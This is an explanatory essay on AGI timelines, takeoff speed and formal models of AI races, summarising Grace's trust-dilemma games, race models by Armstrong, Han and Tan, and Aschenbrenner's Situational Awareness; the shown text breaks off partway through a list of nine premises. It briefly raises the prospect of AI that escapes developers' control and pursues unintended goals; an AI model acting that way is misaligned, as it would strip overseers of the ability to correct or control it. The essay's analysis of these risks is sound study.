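# Short AGI timelines and the argument for racing: from Situational Awareness to the 2026 calls to slow down

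## Timelines, takeoff speed and the pause debate before 2024

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. In 2024 and 2025, several writers on American national security forecast that it would arrive in about 2027, accepted that it could be catastrophic, and concluded that the United States had to build it before China did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that every month of lead would matter for safety as well as for military power. Other writers agreed about the date and the danger but concluded that everyone should stop. The date alone therefore doesn't settle whether to race or stop, and it is difficult to work out how much of the case for racing depends on it and how much on other premises.

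### Forecasts, leads and advantages

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Writers do not always distinguish it from AGI. OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a higher bar than matching them.

A lead is the time by which one country or company is ahead of its nearest rival. It matters most if it can become a decisive advantage, a military and economic edge so large that rivals can no longer resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and set the threshold at complete world domination. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, argues that advocates of racing mean the same thing when they write of "robust military superiority" or a "decisive economic and military advantage".

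A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. People usually quote it as a single year, but a full forecast is a probability distribution, and two forecasts with the same median can differ widely. For example, two forecasters might both have a median of ten years. The first uses a bell curve centered on year ten with a standard deviation of three years, which gives about a 1% chance of AGI within three years and almost no chance that it takes more than twenty. The second thinks a breakthrough could come at any time, so each year, if AGI has not yet arrived, it has the same chance of arriving, about 6.7%. That gives a 19% chance of AGI within three years and a 25% chance that it takes more than twenty.

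The two would give the same date, but the second has much more reason to prepare both for an emergency and for a long wait. The same caution applies to short timelines, meaning forecasts that put AGI within about five years. Someone whose median is three years still sees a 50% chance that AGI will take longer.

### Arrival and takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from AGI to superintelligence. The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones.

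Not everyone measures takeoff from the arrival of AGI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a sudden breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration, which he thought more likely. Scott Alexander reports Christiano's economic test in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some full four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff would give governments some years of obvious upheaval in which to prepare.

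Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave the economist's version of the question its most detailed treatment in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that AGI would need perhaps 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) as AI at the 20% mark, then simulated how fast rising investment and AI-assisted research would provide it. The median was about three years, with a tenth of the simulations taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth taking more than 12.5.

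Davidson guessed that the further step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. He reasoned that AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, and that software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year. His model's median date for AGI was 2043, a long timeline that is consistent with his prediction of a very fast takeoff.

The term "slow takeoff" has made takeoff speed easy to confuse with timelines. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, one writer admitted to having long misread it as a claim about calendar time, when Christiano had meant a smooth takeoff. Christiano also happened to expect longer timelines, which added to the confusion. A smooth takeoff can be quicker than an abrupt one, because AI that is already useful speeds up the research on its successors.

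Timelines and takeoff speed are separate but related, and people have disagreed about whether shorter timelines make a fast takeoff more or less likely. Davidson found that takeoff tends to be faster if AGI is easier to build. If today's systems need little extra computing power to reach AGI, the gap between partial and full automation can also be small, and developers could cross most of it just by giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held nearly the opposite view. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, he compared the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and called short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest. Shorter timelines seemed to him "more amenable to coordination" and also likelier to bring a slower takeoff, because there would be less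 of a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that developers could suddenly apply to a new system.

Davidson and Altman can both be right, because Davidson was asking what follows if the technical problem turns out to be easy, and Altman was asking what follows if developers start early on a problem of given difficulty. Several people in the discussion suspected Altman of rationalizing what his company wanted to do anyway. One argued that the release of ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made coordination harder, and another pointed out that Altman's later fundraising for chip factories would add to the overhang he worried about. Still, his argument is a useful challenge to the assumption that an early date always counts against cooperation.

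Takeoff speed may matter more to the case for racing than the date of AGI, because it determines how much advantage a lead gives. If AGI turns into superintelligence in six months, a country that is a year ahead reaches superintelligence before its rival reaches AGI. If the transition takes ten years, a country with the same lead has systems fairly similar to its rival's for most of the decade. This holds whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2047. It is less clear whether a gradual takeoff could also end in a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, had argued that it could, even if AI's effects resembled an Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he found an important flaw in one of his key arguments and changed his overall view accordingly.

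### What could go wrong

The case that such systems could be catastrophic usually combines loss of control, misuse and concentration of power. Developers could lose control of AI that is more capable than they are and pursues goals they did not intend. People could also use it to do harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, cites in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) a drug-design model that researchers showed could generate novel biochemical weapons. And whoever controlled the most capable systems could gain power over everyone else, which is why OpenAI listed an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence as a danger alongside misaligned superintelligence. Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, reported in Time that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she surveyed in 2022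 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The mix of fears affects policy, because who builds the systems matters far more to someone who mainly fears domination by a rival state than to someone who mainly fears loss of control.

### The 2023 letter and the reply about China

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

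The letter gave no date for AGI. In its FAQs, the institute assumed only that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected". Fortune (2023) noted that the letter also did not explain how anyone would verify a pause.

A common reply was that China would not stop. Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The same month, Alexandr Wang, then an AI entrepreneur, insisted that the United States had to move fastest. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said in 2021 that China was not busy stopping things because of regulation. Mateusz takes all three remarks from an article by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding in *Foreign Affairs*. He adds that people who talked of an AI race in those years often left it unclear whether they meant ordinary economic competition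 or a contest for world domination.

The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. The first answer is sound but helps little, because the institute conceded that the new regulators and audits it wanted would take longer than six months, and a pause that long might let a rival close the gap. The second answer is more important, but it persuades only people who already think that loss of control is likely.

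People who objected to a pause by pointing to China also tended to treat a proposal for everyone to pause as a proposal for America to pause alone. Alexander later satirized this habit in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause and the opponent keeps arguing against a unilateral one. Chinese opinion also varied. Some Chinese professionals signed the letter, according to the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023).

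By the autumn, even people who feared extinction from AI were not defending a plain six-month pause. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that the organizers of one of their debates could not find anyone to argue for it. Most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so companies might make up the lost progress in one jump afterwards.

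Some preferred what Alexander called a surgical pause, in which developers would stop only when dangerous AI was imminent and then use their whole lead for safety research. If the West were about to build such AI and China were two years behind, the pause would last just under two years. When to begin depends on the timeline, and this is the plan's weak point, because a government or company would have to recognize that dangerous AI was imminent and know how far ahead it was.

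Others wanted to pause until a regulator was in place, or to stop altogether for as long as possible. The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed any pause because she expected it to push research into less careful countries and leave safety researchers without advanced models to study. David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, came away thinking that people disagreed mostly about predictions and little about values. People who expected alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) to go well opposed pausing, and those who expected it to go badly were mostly willing to change their minds if specific systems proved safe.

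### Is it a race at all?

Three months before the letter, Grace (2022) had attacked the premise behind the China reply. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she argued that people had dismissed slowing down with far less thought than they gave to the much stranger project of building a safe superintelligence. She pointed out that restraint is quite ordinary, since countries have held back nuclear power, gene drives and human cloning, in some cases without any explicit agreement and despite the money to be made.

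Her central argument uses three small games. Two players each choose whether to build, and building costs one unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes all ten units the other owns. In what she calls the suicide race, any building destroys everything, so both lose ten. In the third game there is a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds, and otherwise the arms-race rules apply. The payoffs to one player are:

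| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

A player does best to build in the arms race and to hold back in the suicide race, whatever the other player does. In the third game, the best move is to copy the other player, building if they will (a payoff of −6 rather than −10) and holding back if they will (0 rather than −1). This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning but races if it expects the other to race.

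The same payoffs show how the best choice changes with the probability of destruction, *p*. Building against a player who holds back is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 45%. Against a player who builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, the best choice depends on what each side believes the other will do. These percentages mean little because, as Grace stresses, she made the numbers up, and extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of a research programme. Even so, two governments with identical timelines should behave differently if they disagree about the danger or about each other's intentions.

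One argument for racing is that the rival may build AGI anyway, care less about safety and have worse values, so even a small chance of winning safely is worth pursuing. Grace tested this in a spreadsheet where each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, unsafe AGI carries only a 7% risk of doom (and a further 7% risk of locking in a mediocre future), the rival puts no effort into safety, and putting all of one's own effort into safety cuts one's chance of winning from 50% to zero. The best policy is still to put everything into safety, provided the rival benefits from half of that work. The answer would change if the rival ignored the research or never saw it, and Grace claims only that the case for speed is not obvious.

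She thought the usual argument about China could also support slowing down. If fear of China is all that stops the United States from regulating AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. She also thought that slowing a dangerous technology was good under a wide range of assumptions, while an arms race was good only under very specific ones. In a footnote on how far to trust such specific reasoning, she quoted Aschenbrenner's warning against radical schemes for steering the long-run future. She also thanked him for discussion.

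Grace conceded that even great efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but argued that in that time safety research advances, public opinion shifts and relations between governments change. Two extra years lengthen a three-year timeline by two-thirds but a thirty-year one by only a fifteenth, so on this argument delay is more valuable when timelines are short, if anyone can arrange it in time. She mentioned in passing that racing also leaves less time to make AI safe, but she did not include that effect in her games.

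## Race models from 2013 to 2023: what a short horizon does to caution

Players in Grace's games choose once whether to build, and the games don't account for time. Most formal models of AI races are narrower and describe how much caution competitors give up once they are racing. The best-known of these also leaves out time. A later one makes the length of the race a variable and gives the clearest theoretical reason to think that short timelines encourage recklessness.

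### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

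A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the team's enmity toward the rival. An enmity of 0 means the team does not care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

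Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which all capabilities are public. If µ is 2, so that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
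| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity makes the race more dangerous because it is the only reason to cut corners. More teams usually make it more dangerous too, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with more teams a weak one is less likely to win. Similarly, UChicago Harris (2026) reports that in a newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, firms shift resources from safety to speed as more competitors enter.

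A team that knows nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 lets the leader take every precaution. This is a simple version of Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead matters for safety, but racing widens a lead only if the rival does not speed up in response.

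The model doesn't include a date for AGI. The teams choose once, and the result is the same whether AGI is two years away or fifty. Armstrong and colleagues mention duration only in their conclusion, where they describe teams gradually cutting precautions until no team gains by cutting further. A short timeline could still matter indirectly. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues compare the no-information case to AI research in 2013, when groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If developers learn where they stand as AGI gets closer, the race becomes more like the cases in the more dangerous columns of the table.

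### How the length of the race changes the choice

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, made time explicit. Two teams compete for "AI supremacy" in some domain, which need not be AGI. The model has these variables:

- *W* is the number of rounds a careful team needs to finish.
- *s* is the speed a team gains by skipping safety precautions. A team that always skips them finishes in *W*/*s* rounds.
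- *B* is the prize for finishing first. Teams that finish together split it.
- *b* is the market benefit the teams share each round, in proportion to their speed.
- *c* is the cost of following the precautions for a round.
- *p* is the chance that a team which always skips precautions suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.
- *f* is the chance, each round, that others discover a team's unsafe work, in which case it earns nothing from the market that round.

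Each team follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, where it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. The paper compares average payoffs per round and simulates a population in which teams tend to imitate whoever earns more.

A race counts as short if the prize per round, *B*/*W*, is much larger than the market benefit *b*. Two safe teams then do better than two unsafe ones if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But safe play spreads through the population only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), a much higher threshold. Suppose a team plays one match against a safe rival and one against an unsafe rival. If it plays safe, it collects half a prize in total. If it plays unsafe and avoids disaster, it collects one and a half prizes, *s* times as fast.

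If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all the teams would be better off if they all took precautions, but they learn to skip them. Adding teams widens this range. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because there is a greater chance that at least one of them will skip precautions and win.

For a worked example, take the values that Han and colleagues used in their own charts: a prize of 10,000, a market benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1, a speed gain of 1.5, a 60% chance of disaster and a 10% chance of discovery each round. In a race of 100 rounds, two safe teams each average 50 a round from the prize and 2 from the market, and pay 1 for safety, which leaves 51. If one of them skips precautions, it finishes in 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round, plus about 2 from the market. It has only a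 40% chance of keeping this, but that is still worth 60.9 a round. The average payoffs for races of 100 and a million rounds are:

| | 100 rounds, safe rival | 100 rounds, unsafe rival | 1,000,000 rounds, safe rival | 1,000,000 rounds, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 51.0 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| Play unsafe | 60.9 | 30.8 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

In the short race, a team does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, even though each would get 51 if both took precautions and only 30.8 if neither did. In the long race, the prize is worth at most 0.015 a round, and nearly all the income comes from the market. Saving the cost of safety is not worth a 60% chance of losing that income, so a team does better by taking precautions whatever its rival does.

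With the same values, unsafe play is always better in races of up to about 7,400 rounds, and safe play is always better beyond about 62,500. In between, each team does best to copy the other, which is a trust dilemma. This supports the idea that longer timelines make restraint easier. But the result depends on the prize per round, so a race ten times as long has the same effect as a prize ten times smaller. In a race of 1,000 rounds, skipping precautions against a safe rival yields a payoff of 6.9, compared with 6.0 for playing safe. A government that expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage might therefore be tempted to skip precautions even if it thought AGI was thirty years away.

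The length of a race also affects whether the threat of retaliation works. A conditional team that is careful for one round against an unsafe rival loses almost nothing in a very long race, but in a short one it falls behind for good and loses the prize, even though it matches its rival's speed from then on.

Some of the results depend on debatable choices. The model averages payoffs per round, which makes finishing sooner valuable in itself. This is why two unsafe teams can do better than two safe ones in a short race if the risk is below 33%. If the model counted the total prize instead, mutual caution would be better at any level of risk, and individual incentives would work against the common interest at risks from zero to about 67%.

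The paper also concludes that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. With a 40% chance of disaster, for instance, two unsafe teams in the million-round race would average 1.19 each, compared with 1.01 for two safe teams. But safety here costs a safe team half its market income, and a disaster costs a team only its earnings, so the result has little bearing on AI that could kill everyone. If a disaster also hurt the safe rival, the short race would change little, because a safe team that loses to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left to lose.

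Perhaps the model's most important omission is the usual worry about short timelines, that there would be too little time to make AI safe. In the model, the chance of disaster depends on how often a team skips precautions, and teams don't learn to build safer systems over extra rounds. Short races are dangerous only because careful teams lose the prize. A mistaken belief in a short race could therefore do as much harm as a correct one. The 2020 journal version of *To Regulate or Not* makes a similar point, that belief in a race can create one.

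### Close rivals and confident forecasts

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the 2013 model, so the state with the highest score is no longer certain to win. A state with a lead of *k* over its rival wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)), where *m* is what they call decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.5 has a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99% chance if *m* is 10. When a small lead hardly affects who wins, states have little reason to give up safety for it, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

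This model doesn't include calendar time either, but the paper connects decisiveness to forecasts. It argues that states are more likely to see a race as decisive if they expect rapid progress or feel certain about the main technical facts, and gives the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent far more on the project, and later went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere.

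The United States had also entered the war by then, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from better forecasts. If the paper is right, though, confidence in a date may matter as much as the date. A government that was sure AGI would arrive in 2027 would have more reason to cut corners than one with the same median forecast but much more doubt.

They also qualified the earlier finding that information is dangerous. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may cut corners if they find they are close, or compete less if they find they are far apart. Public information is riskier than private information only if the race is highly decisive. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Albert Einstein later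 wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In both cases, people acted on a timeline for their rival that was much too short.

Narrowing the gap between rivals can make a race more or less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the trailing state is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, it deploys the risky technology, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can partly or wholly backfire, because states may respond by taking more risks with it.

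A larger lead does not always make a deal easier. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) considered a bargain in which the lagging state gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that when the prize is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such games. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. In exploratory analysis, they chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These results fit the idea that people take more risks when they are behind. The experiment did not test whether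 a shorter race makes people more reckless, because it varied only the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%).

### Deciding whether to race

These models don't settle whether a particular country should join a race. In both the 2013 model and Han and colleagues' model, every player is already racing, and even a team that takes every precaution is still trying to win. The players also have no nationality or system of government. Any reason to prefer one winner over another can enter only through the values for enmity or the prize, which the modellers choose.

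A small extension of the 2013 model shows how much the case for racing depends on enmity. Suppose there are two countries, neither knows its own capability, and µ is 0.5. One of them can stay out, in which case the other takes every precaution because it has no competitor. If enmity is 0.5, racing gives a 50% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.375, while staying out is worth 0.5. If enmity is 1, racing gives a 75% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.125, while staying out is worth 0. The country should therefore stay out in the first case and race in the second, even though the second race is more dangerous and the technology is the same. The case for racing would be stronger if the rival would be careless even without competition.

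A few newer models deal with timing directly, including one that Bostrom published in 2026. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) assumes that the chance of a safe AGI after *t* years of safety research is 1 − e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the rate at which that research succeeds. If *λ* is 0.1 a year, the chance is 26% after three years, 63% after ten and 95% after thirty, so a short timeline is dangerous even if nobody cuts corners on safety.

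In Tan's game, whoever deploys AGI first takes nearly all the benefit, but a disaster would harm both players equally. The expected loss from disaster is the same whichever player deploys first, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between deploying first and letting the rival do so. A player therefore deploys if the benefit of being first, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of deployment, however terrible a disaster would be.

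For example, suppose the winner takes everything, deployment subtracts 1 from the payoff, and a disaster subtracts 100 from each player's payoff. After three years of safety research, a player would rush to deploy if AGI were worth more than about 4, although deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than about 290. After thirty years, these thresholds fall to about 1 and 6. With more time for research, rushing is much less harmful, but neither player has a reason to wait.

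A player who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has a further reason to rush. If it thinks its own chance of success is ten percentage points higher, preventing the rival from going first is worth another 10 in this example. Both players can believe their own AGI would be safer, and the effect grows stronger the more they fear a disaster.

This result depends on the rival deploying anyway. If one player's restraint would lead the other to wait, waiting reduces the danger, and the harm a disaster would do matters again. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the race has already started and whether anyone can still stop it.

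Racing can also leave less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of an actor that doubles its speed of development by racing, which halves the time safety researchers have to work on systems at each level of capability. If that cut the time before AGI from ten years to five, then under Tan's formula the chance of a safe AGI in the example above would fall from 63% to 39%.

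## June 2024: how Situational Awareness argues from AGI by 2027 to a race

The models of AI races do not establish how much a country should care about losing one. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that the United States should care very much, because whoever led in superintelligence would dominate everyone else. He began with a forecast of AGI by 2027, argued that a very fast takeoff would follow, and concluded that no treaty could prevent a contest with China.

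Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He published the 165-page essay on 4 June and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it. His financial interest in rapid progress is a reason to check his numbers, which he drew from public information, general knowledge of the field and, he admits, San Francisco gossip.

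### Counting orders of magnitude

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute separated OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from its GPT-4 (2023). He then asks how many more orders of magnitude developers would add by the end of 2027.

Some of the growth comes from computing power. Developers had roughly tripled the computing power used for their largest models each year for about fifteen years, which is half an order of magnitude a year. *Situational Awareness* calls another hundredfold increase very likely by the end of 2027 and a thousandfold increase plausible, though the latter would need a cluster of chips costing more than $100 billion.

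The rest comes from better algorithms, which let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. On ImageNet, a test of image recognition, the computing power needed for a given score fell by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. In orders of magnitude, his estimates are:

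| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 (best guess 2) |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess 5) |

The best guess of five orders of magnitude is a little higher than the trends imply. If computing power and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year, they add four in four years, which is less than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Reaching five with two from algorithms requires three from computing power, and he called three plausible rather than very likely.

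He also adds "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious limitations that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of practical tasks before any such work, 20% as OpenAI released it, and nearly 40% after further training and better tools. Aschenbrenner thought the gains from unhobbling were roughly as large as those from computing power or algorithms, but he could not measure them on the same scale.

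Above all, Aschenbrenner expected models to become able to work on one problem for longer. GPT-4 could usefully think for a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would be like several months of work. If a relationship found in the board game Hex also held for language models, thinking for that long would help as much as about 1,000 times more training. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that developers would need between six months and three years to work out how to make models do this. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on like a new employee.

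The trends describe what goes into a model, so predicting what the model can do takes a further step. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and infers that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a doctorate. This is the loosest step in the forecast, and he partly concedes this when he calls such comparisons difficult and flawed. Kannegieter (2024) soon argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the assumptions behind the 2027 date needed more scrutiny.

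Aschenbrenner also defines AGI in a slightly unusual way, as AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, though he expects the same systems to automate nearly every job that people can do remotely. The rest of his argument needs only the narrower definition, because the takeoff he describes starts with automated AI research. His conclusion doesn't depend on robots arriving at the same time, or on hospitals and law firms adopting the technology quickly.

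*Situational Awareness* hedges its forecast of AGI by 2027 more than its reputation suggests. Aschenbrenner writes that the error bars are large and that there is "a very real chance things stall out". His main worry was that developers were running out of text to train on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, and a large archive of the web contained only about 30 trillion after deduplication. He also thought a breakthrough could bring AGI even sooner. At different points he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", writes that the world is on course for it, and, in the section *V. Parting Thoughts*, describes the whole story as the single most likely scenario. These claims differ in strength, and none of them gives a probability, since the most likely of many scenarios can easily have less than a 50% chance.

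### This decade or bust

In an addendum to the forecast, Aschenbrenner explains why he puts so much probability on this decade. He used to think that nobody knew what AGI would take, so forecasts should spread the probability over many decades. He later decided that the uncertainty should be over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years, and that developers were adding those exceptionally fast. He expected about five in four years, when even Moore's law, the trend in computer chips, had brought only 1 to 1.5 in a decade.

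He did not expect this to last. Companies could go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending a hundred billion or a trillion, but spending could then grow only about as fast as the economy. Chip designers would finish adapting their chips to AI, and most of the talented people who might work on algorithms would already be doing so. He concluded that if all this did not produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI might be a long way off.

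Any forecast of this kind has a high peak followed by a long tail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AGI needs up to 15 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4, with every amount in that range equally likely. If developers add 1.25 orders of magnitude a year from 2024 to 2031, there is a 33% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and a 67% chance by the end of 2031. If they then slow to 0.25 a year, the remaining third of the probability is spread over the next twenty years, and the chance of AGI arriving in any given year falls from 8.3% to 1.7%.

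The slowdown would also shrink the advantage of being ahead. A country with a two-year lead has about 300 times its rival's effective compute if growth is 1.25 orders of magnitude a year, but only about three times as much if growth is 0.25 orders of magnitude a year.

### From AGI to superintelligence

*Situational Awareness* makes its takeoff argument in chapter II, "From AGI to Superintelligence". Aschenbrenner estimates that by 2027 AI companies will have tens of millions of advanced chips, enough to generate about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes that a person thinks at about 6,000 tokens an hour, so those chips could do the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves roughly 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers a leading laboratory had.

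Situational Awareness claims that a million times as many researchers would make research only ten times faster, so that algorithms would improve by five orders of magnitude in one year instead of ten. That would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from AGI.

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the tenfold speed-up is realistic. Aschenbrenner thinks the most serious obstacle is computing power for experiments, because automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. But he argues that they would use it more efficiently by making fewer mistakes, choosing better experiments and testing more ideas on small models. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed that most projects would need only a third to a tenth of the computing power if they avoided bugs and pointless experiments.

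His friend James Bradbury raised what Aschenbrenner considers the best counterargument. Tens of thousands of academics already do machine learning research, yet they contribute little to the leading models. Bradbury attributes this to their lack of computing power, which suggests that extra researchers are of little use without it. Aschenbrenner answers that most academics work on other problems, don't know the laboratories' methods, and can't think at a hundred times human speed. These are reasonable replies, but the tenfold figure remains an educated guess. He also cites Davidson in support, who expected a similarly fast takeoff from AGI in about 2043, so the argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving by 2027.

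Aschenbrenner also describes a more gradual version. In it, AI systems that can work as engineers but have some blind spots make research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027. A year later, AI does more than 90% of the work and research goes at least three times faster. A year after that, research goes ten times faster and superintelligence follows. He expects the step from fully automated research to superintelligence to take about a year, or at most a few years.

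### The case for racing, premise by premise

From here the argument moves to national security. It has nine premises:

1. AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. This is the date.
2. Automated research will then compress a decade of progress into about a year. This is the takeoff speed.
3. A lead of months could therefore be decisive. This requires a fast takeoff.
4. China can compete, and will try to once its leaders see what AGI is worth. This depends partly on the date, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.
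5. A Chinese victory could end freedom elsewhere and make the Communist Party's rule permanent. This depends on politics and on how powerful superintelligence is.
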